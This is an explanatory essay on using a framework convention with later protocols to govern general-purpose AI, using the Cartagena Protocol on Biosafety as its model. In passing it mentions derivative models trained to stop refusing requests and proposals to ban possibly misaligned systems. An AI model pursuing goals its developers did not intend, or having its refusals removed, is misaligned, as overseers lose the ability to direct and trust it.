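# Framework treaties with protocols as a way to govern risks from general-purpose AI

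## Framework conventions, protocols and general-purpose AI models

A framework convention is a treaty that sets common aims, general duties and standing institutions, and leaves the detailed rules to later treaties called protocols. States have used the form mainly for environmental problems such as ozone depletion, climate change and biodiversity loss. Legal scholars have now proposed it for artificial intelligence (AI). The closest precedent among existing protocols seems, at least at first sight, to be the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, under which countries assess certain genetically modified organisms and decide whether to allow their import.

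Lawyers use "treaty" for any written agreement between states that international law governs. States may call a treaty a "convention", "agreement", "charter", "protocol" or something else, and the choice normally has no overriding legal effect, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*. A protocol is therefore a treaty in its own right, and a state has to accept it separately. The word has other uses (the 1967 refugee protocol simply supplements an earlier treaty), but under a framework convention it means an instrument with specific obligations that carry out the convention's general objectives.

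### The two-step method

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, a study of how a framework convention on AI might work, Villalobos and Maas define framework conventions by a two-step process. States first agree on duties and mechanisms without fully specifying them, then add the details through protocols. These conventions are usually multilateral and aim to include most or all states. They are also "law-making" treaties, meaning that each party must fulfil its duties whether or not the others fulfil theirs.

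A framework convention normally contains at least three kinds of clause, all of which appear in the Centre for International Law's text of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*. The first is the objective, which is to protect human health and the environment against harm from changes to the ozone layer. The second is a set of broad duties. Article 2 requires parties, according to their means and capabilities, to take "appropriate measures", cooperate in research, and adopt laws or policies against activities under their control "should it be found" that these harm people or the environment by changing the ozone layer, or are likely to. It does not specify which chemicals to cut or by when. As Villalobos and Maas point out, even duties this vague bind the parties as soon as the convention enters into force, though it would be hard to show that a government had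 breached them.

The remaining clauses set up the convention's institutions. A Conference of the Parties (COP), the regular meeting of the member states, reviews how the convention is working, considers the science and adopts protocols. When it serves a protocol, it is usually called the Meeting of the Parties (MOP). A secretariat prepares the meetings, compiles reports from information that governments submit and circulates drafts. The Vienna Convention and Article 28 of the Convention on Biological Diversity both require the secretariat to send out the text of any proposed protocol at least six months before the meeting that is to adopt it.

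A framework convention can settle little on its own. The first annex to the Vienna Convention, the ozone treaty, lists substances that scientists thought could alter the ozone layer, including CFC-11 and CFC-12, two chlorofluorocarbons then common in refrigeration and spray cans. The annex calls for research and observation but sets no limits. States agreed to limit production and consumption in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, before the Vienna Convention entered into force in September 1988.

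SPREP's *Introduction to Multilateral Environmental Agreements (MEAs)* (2025), a factsheet from the Pacific region's intergovernmental environment programme, gives a second well-known example alongside the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol. States accepted general duties on greenhouse gases in the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992, and industrialised countries took on numerical emission targets in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The third pair is the Convention on Biological Diversity of 1992, which covers conserving species and ecosystems and sharing the benefits of genetic resources, and the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, which covers moving living modified organisms across borders.

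A living modified organism (LMO) is a living organism with a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology. One paragraph of Article 8 of the Convention on Biological Diversity requires each party, "as far as possible and as appropriate", to have domestic means to regulate, manage or control the risks of using and releasing LMOs that are likely to harm biological diversity, also taking human health into account (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2011). The paragraph contains no method for assessing risks and no procedure for notifying another country of a coming shipment. Negotiators included both in the Cartagena Protocol, eight years after the convention.

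### How it differs from other treaties

Villalobos and Maas classify the framework convention using a typology by the legal scholar Catherine Brölmann, who groups treaties by form, normative effect and content. Form largely depends on membership, which may be two states, many states, or a group closed to outsiders. Content is the area of law, such as human rights. The framework convention stands out in its normative effect, meaning how far the text can regulate its subject on its own. Unlike treaties meant to be complete from the start, a framework convention starts out incomplete, and its parties expect to complete it gradually.

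Negotiators of a self-contained treaty settle its rules at the outset. Villalobos and Maas call this the piecemeal approach when the treaty addresses one isolated part of a larger problem, as it stands at the time of negotiation, and creates no mechanism for further agreements. For AI, this approach might produce one treaty on autonomous weapons and another on testing the most capable models, with different members and no common forum.

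Some framework conventions are hybrids of the two designs, with detailed duties where states already agree and general duties elsewhere. The negotiators of the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, for example, wrote detailed rules on transporting waste but left liability for damage to a later protocol. Not every framework convention is meant to be global. The Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024, and a state from outside the negotiating group can join only if the parties agree unanimously.

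Legal sources differ on whether the two-step route makes agreement easier. The United Nations Treaty Collection describes treaty-making through protocols under framework treaties as simpler and faster. Matz-Lück (2009), in *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools*, is more cautious. She sees benefits over piecemeal treaties, but notes that conventions and protocols fall under the ordinary law of treaties and so are not in themselves easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements. She seems to be right about the law, because the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has no separate rules for framework conventions, and each protocol needs its own negotiation and ratifications. However, negotiators of a protocol start with a standing meeting, a secretariat, and a membership that has already accepted the general aim.

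### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty passes through several stages before it binds anyone. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes the wording but creates no obligations. Governments then sign it. For most large treaties, signature is subject to ratification, so a state that signs has shown it is willing to proceed but has not yet consented to the treaty's duties. In the meantime, it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose.

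Ratification is the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty. SPREP distinguishes domestic ratification, in which the government obtains the approval its constitution requires, often a vote in parliament, from international ratification, in which it deposits a formal document with the treaty's depositary. The depositary keeps the treaty's records; for the ozone treaties, it is the Secretary-General of the United Nations. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect.

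A treaty enters into force only when enough states have ratified it, and it then binds only those states. The Vienna Convention needed twenty ratifications or accessions and took effect on the ninetieth day after the twentieth. The biodiversity convention had collected 168 signatures by June 1993 and entered into force on 29 December of that year, ninety days after its thirtieth ratification. Negotiators choose the number and may also require ratification by a particular category of states.

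States repeat all of this for each protocol. By default, a protocol under the Vienna Convention needs eleven ratifications to enter into force, so a fairly small group can go ahead. Under Article 32 of the Convention on Biological Diversity, only the parties to a protocol take decisions under it, though convention parties that have not ratified it may attend as observers. A state that has joined the biodiversity convention but not the Cartagena Protocol still has the general duty to control the risks of modified organisms, but it is not bound by the protocol's procedures and has no vote on how they develop. This is because the state, when it joined the convention, consented to a process that may produce protocols but did not agree in advance to their contents.

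A state generally cannot join a protocol unless it already belongs to the parent convention or joins it at the same time. The United States signed the biodiversity convention but never ratified it, so it cannot join the Cartagena Protocol without also joining the convention. The ozone regime has the same rule, and a party that withdraws from its convention also leaves its protocols. However, Villalobos and Maas mention that some framework conventions have implementing agreements open to states outside the parent treaty.

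Parties can change the details without negotiating a new protocol, either by amending an existing one or by adding to its annexes. In the ozone regime, amending a protocol takes a two-thirds vote if consensus fails, followed by a further round of ratification. Annexes may deal only with scientific, technical and administrative matters. Under the default rule in the Vienna Convention, a new annex takes effect after six months for every party that has not objected in writing. A party that does nothing is therefore bound by a new annex, but not by a new protocol or amendment.

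### A general-purpose AI model and its life

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The same model may draft a contract, translate a leaflet, write software and explain a laboratory method. Villalobos and Maas use "advanced AI" more broadly, to include narrow systems that outperform people at a specific task, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Narrow systems are probably easier to write a treaty for, because the drafters can at least name the task.

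Suppose that a company in one country, the producing state, builds such a model. It gathers vast amounts of text, computer code and images, and feeds them to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. In the basic form of training, the network predicts the next fragment of a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce it. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months. Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and a law can use that count to set a compute threshold above which duties apply. The model's abilities emerge from training rather than being programmed one by one, and the company learns much of what the model can do by testing it afterwards. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests.

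This process produces a final set of numbers, called the weights, which are stored in computer files. Anyone who has the files and enough computing power can run the model, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

The company now has to decide how to give others access to the model. It may keep the weights on its own servers and sell access. When a user in another country, the receiving state, types a question, the question goes to a data centre, possibly in a third country, and an answer comes back. The company can log what users ask, block an account or a whole country, and replace the model overnight. Alternatively, the company may publish the weights, making the model open-weight. People anywhere can then download it, run it on their own machines and alter it, and the company cannot recall the copies.

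After the model's release, other developers make derivative models from it. They may train it further on medical records or legal judgments, or train it to stop refusing requests. They may merge its weights with those of a related model, or compress them so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. They may also train a second model on the first one's answers, which can give the second model some of the first one's abilities without any of its weights. This last method does not require published weights, because developers can train on the answers of a model that runs on a company's server, whether or not the company's terms allow it.

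Most people use general-purpose AI models through other products. A software firm might build a model into a program for hospital letters, or a bank might use one for customer service, and neither has to tell its users which model is involved. Developers also build agents, which use a model to carry out a task in many steps by searching the web, running code or sending messages. What an agent can do depends on the model's weights and on the tools and permissions its developer gives it, so testing the model alone may miss a risk that appears only in the finished system.

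The Cartagena Protocol applies to physical objects such as a shipment of modified maize seed. The shipment has an exporter and an importer, it crosses a border at a known place, and a laboratory can test it if it knows which genetic change to look for. For certain organisms, the importing state must receive notice and make a decision before the first shipment. Seeds multiply, much as AI models can be copied, but the maize that grows from modified seed can inherit the altered genes, whereas a model trained on another model's answers may carry nothing in its weights that an inspector could match to the source.

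A treaty on AI would have to attach its duties somewhere along this path, whether to the training run, the weights, the service, the derivative model or the finished product. The training run has an identifiable operator and may never leave the producing state. The weights can cross a border as a download without passing through customs, and the service reaches the receiving state as a stream of answers. The central question for a biosafety-style protocol is whether any of these can trigger controls as the shipment does in the Cartagena system, because a general-purpose model may offer no single product that states can name, stop at a border and test for.

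## How the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety works

The Cartagena Protocol requires a procedure of notice and decision, called advance informed agreement, for the first arrival of a particular living modified organism (LMO), such as modified maize seed, in a country where someone intends to release it into the environment. The Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (2000) contains the full text, with forty articles and three annexes. The procedure covers fewer shipments than one might expect, mainly because grain-exporting countries fought to exclude bulk commodities.

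### From a mandate to a treaty

Article 19.3 of the Convention on Biological Diversity required the parties only to "consider the need for and modalities of a protocol" on the safe transfer, handling and use of LMOs. *An Explanatory Guide to the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* (Mackenzie, Burhenne-Guilmin et al., 2003), a legal commentary, traces this wording to a dispute among the convention's negotiators. Some wanted a clause that made a protocol mandatory, but those who would accept only a duty to consider one prevailed. Experts then met in Cairo and Madrid in 1995, and a large majority of the delegations in Madrid favoured a protocol. That November, the convention's COP set up a working group, told it to focus on movements of LMOs across borders and asked it to try to finish in 1998.

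The working group met six times between July 1996 and February 1999. After the fifth meeting, its draft had 43 articles. Fifteen were entirely in square brackets, which mark text that negotiators have not agreed on, and the rest contained another 650 brackets. At the sixth meeting, in Cartagena, Colombia, the chair proposed a compromise text without brackets. The COP held an extraordinary meeting in the same city immediately afterwards to adopt the protocol, but governments could not agree and suspended the meeting.

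Governments disagreed mostly about trade. Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, Uruguay and the United States, known as the Miami Group, wanted free trade in genetically modified commodities. Most developing countries and the European Union wanted the protocol to cover all genetically modified products (Tsioumani, 2021, in *Biosafety*). Governments also disagreed over whether a state could refuse an import as a precaution and how the protocol would relate to World Trade Organization (WTO) rules.

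Informal talks resumed in Vienna in September 1999. Ministers reached the final compromise overnight in Montreal, and the COP adopted the Protocol at 5 a.m. on 29 January 2000. Tsioumani attributes the agreement partly to the recent collapse of the WTO's ministerial conference in Seattle amid protests and to WTO members' failure to set up their own biotechnology group. She also credits public pressure and the chairmanship of Juan Mayr, Colombia's environment minister.

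The Protocol needed fifty ratifications and entered into force on 11 September 2003, almost eight years after the COP ordered the negotiations. It had more than 170 parties by 2021. A state that joins has to accept the whole text, because Article 38 rules out reservations.

### Which organisms and shipments it covers

Article 3 sets three tests for an LMO. First, the organism must be living, meaning it can transfer or replicate genetic material; this includes sterile organisms and viruses. Second, it must have a novel combination of genetic material. Third, that combination must come from "modern biotechnology", meaning either laboratory techniques that work directly on DNA or RNA, or the fusion of cells from different taxonomic families. These techniques must overcome natural barriers to reproduction or recombination and not be ones that traditional breeders use.

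A kernel of modified maize that can still sprout is therefore an LMO, but cooking oil from the same maize is not. The definition depends on how an organism was made, not on how dangerous it is. A herbicide-tolerant plant bred by ordinary crossing falls outside the Protocol, even if it poses much the same risk to neighbouring fields as an engineered one. Governments have since had to decide whether the definition covers genome editing, a newer technique that can alter an organism's own DNA without adding any from elsewhere.

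Article 4 limits the Protocol to LMOs that could harm biodiversity or its sustainable use, with human health as a further consideration. Parties must ensure that people develop, handle, transport, use and release these organisms in ways that prevent or reduce the risks. Advance informed agreement has a much narrower scope. Under Article 7, it applies before the first intentional movement of an LMO into a party for intentional introduction into that party's environment. This covers seed for sowing, fish for release and plants for field trials.

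| Purpose of the shipment | Does advance informed agreement apply? | What the receiving or transit state may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Release into the environment | Yes, before the first import | Approve, attach conditions or refuse |
| Direct use as food or feed, or for processing | No, Article 11 applies instead | Decide under its own law |
| Contained use, such as work in a sealed laboratory | No, if the use meets the importing state's standards | Set those standards and require a risk assessment |
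| Transit through a third country | No | Regulate transport across its territory |
| Human medicine that another international agreement or organisation addresses | No, and the Protocol does not apply to the movement at all | Require a risk assessment before deciding on import |

The exemption for medicines is small. It excludes veterinary products and modified plants or animals used to make human drugs. The exemption for contained use may be larger. Article 3 defines contained use as work inside a facility or other physical structure under measures that effectively limit the organism's contact with the outside environment. However, Mackenzie and colleagues found no specific duty on the exporter to ensure that the organism stays contained after arrival. They suggest that an importing state may be justified in requiring advance informed agreement where a later release is likely.

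Parties may also jointly decide that the procedure does not apply to organisms that are unlikely to cause harm. A single state may waive the procedure for its own imports or let a shipment travel at the same time as the notice. Groups of states may make separate agreements, as long as these do not lower the level of protection.

In Article 7, "first" could mean the first import of an organism from anywhere or the first from each exporting country. Mackenzie and colleagues think the plain wording favours the first import from anywhere. They also ask whether a movement is "intentional" if an exporter ships conventional seed but suspects that some modified seed is mixed in, which the text does not settle.

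### Notification, decision and review

The exporting state must notify the importing state's competent national authority in writing, or require the exporter to do so. Under Annex I, the notification must at least identify the organism, its parent and the donor of the new genes, and describe the modification, the technique used to make it, the intended use, the quantity, and methods for safe handling. It must also include an existing risk assessment report, the organism's legal status in the exporting state, the reasons for any ban there, and the result of any notification to other governments.

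The exporting state's law must require the exporter to give accurate information. A notifier may ask the importing state to keep commercial details confidential, but under Article 21 the general description of the organism, the summary of the risk assessment and the emergency plans cannot be kept confidential.

The importing state has ninety days from receipt to acknowledge the notification. It must say whether the notification appears complete and whether it will follow the procedure in Article 10 or its own domestic law, which must be consistent with the Protocol. Developed countries that already had biosafety laws insisted on the domestic option. Within the same ninety days, a state that follows Article 10 must tell the notifier either that the shipment needs written consent or that it may proceed after at least ninety days without further word.

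If the state requires written consent, it has 270 days from receiving the notification to decide. It can approve the import, with or without conditions, or prohibit it. It can also extend the deadline by a stated period or ask for more information, and the days spent waiting for that information do not count toward the 270. It must give reasons unless it approves without conditions, and it must say how an approval will apply to later imports of the same organism.

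If the importing state fails to acknowledge the notification or fails to decide, its silence does not count as consent. Negotiators discussed this rule at length, and Mackenzie and colleagues explain that it largely protects countries that cannot respond in time, for whatever reason. On their reading, a state that misses the 270-day deadline breaches Article 10, but the exporter does not gain a right to ship. They also note that no article explicitly requires exporting states to hold back a shipment until consent arrives, and they suggest that governments write this requirement into national law.

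Article 10.6 lets an importing state refuse or restrict an organism without proof that it causes harm. A "lack of scientific certainty" about the extent of the organism's potential adverse effects does not prevent the state from acting to avoid or minimise them. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, this applies both when an assessment leaves the extent of the harm unclear and when there is too little information to carry out an assessment. They regard the provision as one of the most explicit uses of the precautionary approach in any multilateral environmental agreement.

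The precautionary approach comes from Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Article 10.6 does not require the damage to be serious or irreversible, or the measure to be cost-effective, so it seems to give the importing state more discretion. Exporting countries feared that governments would use this discretion to protect their own farmers. However, the state must still base its decision on a risk assessment, give reasons for a refusal, and meet its obligations under trade law. Article 10.6 also allows precaution without requiring it, so a state may approve an import despite the same uncertainty.

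Article 26 also allows states, when making decisions, to consider the socio-economic effects of an LMO's impact on biodiversity, especially with regard to the value of biodiversity to indigenous and local communities, as far as their other international obligations permit.

Under Article 12, the importing state may revise its decision on an import at any time in light of new scientific information on potential harm, and must then inform earlier notifiers and give its reasons within thirty days. An exporter may request a review if circumstances have changed in ways that could affect the risk assessment, or if relevant new information has appeared, and the state must answer within ninety days. Exporters cannot use the article simply to argue that the original decision was wrong. Negotiators discussed a right to seek review of decisions that appeared to lack a scientific basis, but did not agree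 on it. Article 12 has no procedure for recovering organisms that farmers have already planted, so a revised decision mostly affects future imports.

### The lighter route for food, feed and processing

Negotiators in Cartagena fought mostly over maize, soybeans and other crops intended for food, animal feed or processing. Exporters argued that grain bound for a mill never enters the environment, and that case-by-case consent would impose prohibitive delays and costs on the trade. Most developing countries replied that grain spills in transit and that farmers may plant it. The compromise kept these commodities within the Protocol but gave them a separate procedure in Article 11.

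This procedure starts when a government approves an LMO for domestic use. If the organism may be exported for food, feed or processing, the government must inform all other parties within fifteen days through the Biosafety Clearing-House, an international information exchange. It must provide the details listed in Annex II, which include a risk assessment report. Approvals for field trials are exempt from this requirement.

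Under the Protocol, the exporter does not have to notify any particular importing state. Each importing state has to monitor the Clearing-House for organisms that might reach its ports and apply its own law to them. A developing country without such a law may declare that it will decide on first imports within 270 days and after a risk assessment under Annex III. The precaution clause has the same wording as Article 10.6. The rule on silence differs slightly, because under Article 11 a failure to decide does not imply consent or refusal. Mackenzie and colleagues consider the practical effect of adding "or refusal" unclear.

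The same kernel can be treated differently under the two routes, depending on what the buyer says it is for. A food crisis in southern Africa in late 2002, before the Protocol entered into force, showed how hard this distinction can be to maintain. Up to 75 percent of the maize the United States donated as food aid may have been genetically modified, and it arrived unmilled, so farmers could have planted it. As Tsioumani describes, Malawi, Mozambique and Zimbabwe offered to accept the maize if it was milled first. Lesotho and Swaziland distributed it unmilled. Zambia refused it, partly to protect its agricultural exports to Europe.

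### How to assess the risk

Every import decision under Article 10 has to rest on a risk assessment. Article 15 requires assessors to work in a scientifically sound manner, using the information in the notification and other available evidence. Annex III sets out the method, in which an assessor

1. identifies new genetic or physical characteristics of the organism that could harm biodiversity, also considering human health;
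2. evaluates how likely each harmful effect is, given how far and in what way the organism will come into contact with the receiving environment;
3. evaluates the consequences if the harm occurs;
4. estimates the overall risk from the likelihood and the consequences;
5. recommends whether the risk is acceptable or manageable, and if necessary how to manage it;
6. deals with remaining uncertainty by requesting more information, managing the risk or monitoring the organism after release.

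The annex has no formula for combining likelihood with consequences and no threshold for acceptable risk, so two competent authorities could follow it and still disagree about the same seed. It does require the assessor to compare the modified organism's risks with those the unmodified parent would pose in the same environment. If ordinary maize already depletes the soil, for example, only the difference that the modification makes should count against the new variety.

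Assessors must also work case by case, since the evidence they need depends on the organism, its intended use and where it will live. Suppose a company has added a gene that makes maize toxic to certain insects. In Mexico, where maize originated and its wild relatives still grow, an assessor would have to consider whether the gene could spread to those plants. In a country without wild relatives, that question hardly matters, and the effect on local insects probably matters more. An assessment from the exporting country is therefore useful evidence about the organism, but it cannot establish the risk in another country.

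Under Annex III, assessors may not assume that a lack of scientific knowledge or consensus indicates a particular level of risk, an absence of risk or an acceptable risk. Article 16 also requires parties to try to ensure that every LMO undergoes a period of observation suited to its life cycle or generation time before its intended use.

The importing state must ensure that an assessment takes place, but it may require the exporter to carry it out and the notifier to pay for it. This helps states with small budgets, although the company that wants to sell the seed may then produce the main evidence on its safety. The protection depends on whether the importing state has people who can check that evidence. The Protocol's preamble acknowledges that many countries have limited capabilities for this, and the COP created a roster of experts to help them.

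Governments have continued to work on the risk assessment method. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety* mentions voluntary guidance on organisms with engineered gene drives, which spread a trait through a wild population. Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway* reports a further decision on risk assessment at the October 2026 meetings in Armenia.

### The Clearing-House, documents and identifiers

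Countries share information about an LMO through a public database and the papers that accompany each shipment. Article 20 established the database, the Biosafety Clearing-House. Each party must post its biosafety laws, summaries of its risk assessments, its final decisions on import or release, and any separate agreements with other states. A small authority can therefore see how others judged the same organism before it begins its own assessment. For seed, the Clearing-House records decisions that two states have reached through direct notification. For commodities, it carries the notice itself, so a state that lacks access may ask for written copies.

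Article 18 sets different documentation rules depending on how the organisms will be used. Documents for organisms intended for release must identify them as LMOs, state their identity and relevant traits, and give any requirements for safe handling, storage, transport and use. They must also include a contact point and a declaration that the shipment complies with the Protocol. Documents for organisms intended for contained use need less detail but must name the person and institution receiving them.

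The requirements for commodities are weaker. The shipping papers need only state that the cargo "may contain" LMOs, state that no one intends to introduce it into the environment, and give a contact point. This wording suits bulk trade, in which grain from many farms mixes in the same silo, but an importing state learns little from it about the cargo. Negotiators left the parties to decide the detailed requirements within two years of the protocol's entry into force. The parties missed that deadline when their second meeting ended without agreement, and they had to take up the issue again in March 2006.

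A state that has approved one organism also needs to know whether the next shipment contains the same one. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that this is not simple without unique identification. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has a system for plants that assigns a nine-character code to each transformation event, meaning one particular insertion of DNA into a plant's genome. The code MON-00810-6 stands for a widely grown insect-resistant maize. Breeders can cross the inserted gene into many varieties without changing the code. Annex II requires governments to include any such identifier when they report a commodity to the Clearing-House. Under Annex III, assessors are to consider methods for detecting the organism and how sensitive and reliable those methods are. With a suitable test, an inspector can check whether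 a shipment matches its papers.

### A first shipment of maize seed

Suppose a seed company in a country that is party to the Protocol wants to sell insect-resistant maize to farmers in Kenya for planting. No one has imported this organism into Kenya before. The notification goes to the National Biosafety Authority, Kenya's competent authority under the Protocol, according to KBC's *NBA reaffirms commitment to biosafety, environmental protection* (2026). In this invented case the authority follows Article 10, though it could apply Kenyan law instead.

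| Date | What happens | Effect under the Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The authority receives the notification, including a risk assessment from the exporting country | It has until 4 April to acknowledge and until 1 October to decide |
| 1 February 2027 | The authority acknowledges receipt and says that it requires written consent | The company may not treat later silence as permission |
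| 3 May 2027 | The authority asks for field data on the maize's effect on local insects that are not pests | The clock stops |
| 2 July 2027 | The company supplies the data at its own expense | The sixty days of waiting do not count, so the deadline moves to 30 November |
| 8 November 2027 | The authority approves the import on condition that the company monitors insects near the fields | It sends its reasons to the company and posts the decision in the Clearing-House |
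| 14 February 2028 | The first seed arrives | The papers state the organism's identity and traits and declare compliance |

If the authority had not replied by 30 November, the company would have had no consent and could only have pressed for an answer. A second shipment in 2029 would not require the full procedure, because the organism would no longer be new to Kenya. The authority could still ask for notice or a further risk assessment.

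Suppose monitoring then shows unexpected losses of pollinating insects, and the authority withdraws its approval on 4 March 2030. It has until 3 April to inform the company and the Clearing-House and explain why. If the company later obtains relevant new data, it may ask for a review, and the authority must answer in writing within ninety days.

If the company had sold the same maize to a Kenyan mill, it would not have needed to send a notification under the Protocol. The exporting country's government would have posted its own approval in the Clearing-House within fifteen days of granting it, possibly years before the sale. The Kenyan authority would have had to find the entry and apply national law before the ship arrived.

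## The case for a broad AI convention with protocols added later

The Cartagena negotiators could write deadlines and an assessment method for maize seed because they knew roughly what they were regulating and how it might do harm. Supporters of a broad AI convention doubt that governments know as much about advanced AI, so they want states to agree on common aims now and negotiate most of the detailed rules as they learn more about the technology. Villalobos and Maas make the main legal argument for this approach. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) outlines a convention, nine possible protocols and the institutions for one of those protocols.

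### One regime instead of rival blocs

Villalobos and Maas base much of their case on the expectation that, if present divisions continue, governments will conclude detailed AI treaties only with like-minded partners. The United States and allies such as the United Kingdom, the European Union, South Korea and Japan might agree on model safety, with duties light enough to protect their technical lead. China might then organise a second treaty among countries in the Global South that feel shut out, with strong duties to share the benefits of AI and strict duties to reduce its risks. The two sets of rules could conflict, and the split could entrench the advantage of countries that already have the leading models.

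A framework convention could put both sides' concerns into one treaty. Its parties would accept general duties to reduce the risks of advanced AI and share its benefits, and would settle the amounts and methods in protocols. Villalobos and Maas think earlier framework conventions have bridged divides of this kind. They cite work on the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which Cold War opponents negotiated. But the precedent is mixed. States have discussed autonomous weapons under that convention for years, and Goldberg, in *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*, mentions a recent setback in efforts to negotiate a binding treaty on them.

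Some recent events fit the forecast. Goldberg notes that governments' perceptions of AI risk diverge sharply, particularly between developed and developing countries. China has proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), an expert report with co-leads in Beijing and Cambridge. In July 2026, the law professor Kira Sazonova said in *Юрист Сазонова о регулировании ИИ*, an item from the Russian state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru, that the organisation had been established in Shanghai the week before, with Russia and China taking part. WAICO is not yet a rival treaty bloc, and with a wide enough membership it could become the common forum that Villalobos and Maas want.

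When Grok, the chatbot of the American company xAI, produced sexualised deepfakes, major jurisdictions reacted within days, but without common rules each acted under its own law and timetable. xAI then said it would block such images where they are illegal. An article in Just Security, an American law and policy journal, calls the result a "regulatory patchwork". The case supports common minimum rules, but it is weaker evidence for a broad convention, since a single treaty on deepfakes could have filled the same gap.

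Villalobos and Maas also favour breadth because AI is increasingly a general-purpose technology that depends on a concentrated development chain. Separate treaties on deepfakes, weapons and model safety might therefore all regulate the same few companies and models. A single regime could at least make the duties consistent.

### Agreeing early and adding detail later

Villalobos and Maas also appeal to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology*. When a technology is new, governments and companies can still change it cheaply, but they cannot foresee most of its effects. By the time they can see the effects, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

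This problem can arise with a general-purpose model within a few years. Before release, a developer could easily remove an ability, but may not know that anyone will misuse it. Once hospitals and banks have built products on the model, the misuse may be obvious, but withdrawing the model would also disrupt their work.

States that wrote a single detailed treaty today would have to set the rules while they know least. Villalobos and Maas warn that pressure and rushed compromises could produce a poor text, which could then remain in place for decades because multilateral treaties are hard to amend. Under a framework convention, states would commit early to the aims and institutions and postpone the choices that depend on better evidence. This preserves what economists call option value, the benefit of choosing later with more information.

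This argument addresses only half of the dilemma. While states wait for better evidence, companies keep building on the technology and governments keep buying it, so changing course becomes harder. A standing COP would save the time of creating a forum, but it would not stop this growing dependence. The case for waiting therefore depends on how likely protocols are to arrive while states can still act on them.

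### A place in later negotiations

A convention also gives its members some assurance that they will have a part in writing later rules, a point Villalobos and Maas take from the legal scholar Timothy Meyer. When states set up a collective body such as a COP, they give up some of their freedom to choose negotiating partners issue by issue, but every member can expect to take part when the others draft a protocol.

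For a country without a leading AI company, the convention's main attraction may be a say in rules that the AI-producing states could otherwise agree among themselves and present to everyone else. A powerful state gives up some freedom by joining, so joining is a more credible sign of commitment than signing a declaration.

The assurance covers the negotiation of a protocol, but may not cover later decisions under it if a state declines to ratify. Powerful states could also take a difficult subject to a smaller group outside the convention. Meyer claims only that such bodies can, at best, help limit this kind of selective negotiation.

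### The risk of an empty institution

The obvious danger is that governments will adopt the convention but never add protocols. They could sign it, meet every year and tell voters that they had regulated AI, while companies carried on much as before. Villalobos and Maas discuss this danger using the term "empty institutions", which they apply to institutions that do not function or have too little power. The term comes from the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov's *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics* (2020).

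Supporters of a broad convention argue that almost any agreement may be better than none if the alternative leaves large parts of AI governance unregulated. The conference of the parties or networks of national contact points could gradually refine vague duties. General duties also tend to set a minimum without a maximum, so an ambitious government could go well beyond the common text. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for instance, mentions taxes and price policies as measures that states may use to reduce demand, and leaves them free to adopt others.

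However, less ambitious governments may do only the minimum. Villalobos and Maas acknowledge this and cite research that blames delays in cutting emissions at least partly on the climate convention's lack of concrete obligations. They also concede that an AI convention might create an illusion of comprehensive regulation and crowd out better solutions. Some states might ratify the convention but refuse to join the protocols that contain the real duties.

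Their reply is persuasive if the realistic alternative is no treaty at all, but much less so if a weak convention would displace a stronger treaty that some states were ready to sign. Their forecast of rival blocs suggests that a strong global treaty is not available, but the same divisions would probably also hinder negotiations over the protocols. Matz-Lück similarly treats the need for a framework convention as a sign of political stalemate.

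A convention that provided only another expert body and another annual meeting would add little to what the United Nations (UN) already has. The General Assembly has adopted terms for an independent scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Shortly before the Dialogue's first session, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) warned in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that it could become "a symbolic event". They wanted it to produce a short list of priority tasks, name the people responsible for them and set a regular reporting cycle. None of this requires a treaty, so a convention's value would have to come from binding duties and a working procedure for adopting protocols.

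### How a hybrid convention would reduce the risk

Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid convention. It would cover many subjects, including scientific assessment, safety standards, joint research, emergency response and benefit sharing, but also set detailed obligations wherever states already agree. As evidence of agreement, they cite two 2024 General Assembly resolutions, one led by the United States and the other by China, in which member states supported AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", respects human rights and benefits everyone.

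They also see growing support among governments and experts for prohibiting some kinds of AI. For example, they suggest banning the development or deployment of highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, that may be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or that people could misuse very easily and widely. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* makes a similar demand. Its signatories wanted governments to set such limits by the end of 2026, according to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*.

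Supporting a resolution or an open letter is far from agreeing to a prohibition. The two resolutions show that states accept the same general aims, but a ban would need a definition that inspectors and courts could apply. "Longer-range planning" would be particularly difficult to define because developers already sell agents for multi-step tasks. States might well agree on fewer detailed duties than Villalobos and Maas expect.

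To keep later protocols from stalling, the convention would list the protocols that its parties must negotiate, perhaps with time limits. The COP could add protocols to the list to address unforeseen problems. This would be a stronger mandate than the one behind the Cartagena Protocol, though each state could still decline to ratify any resulting protocol.

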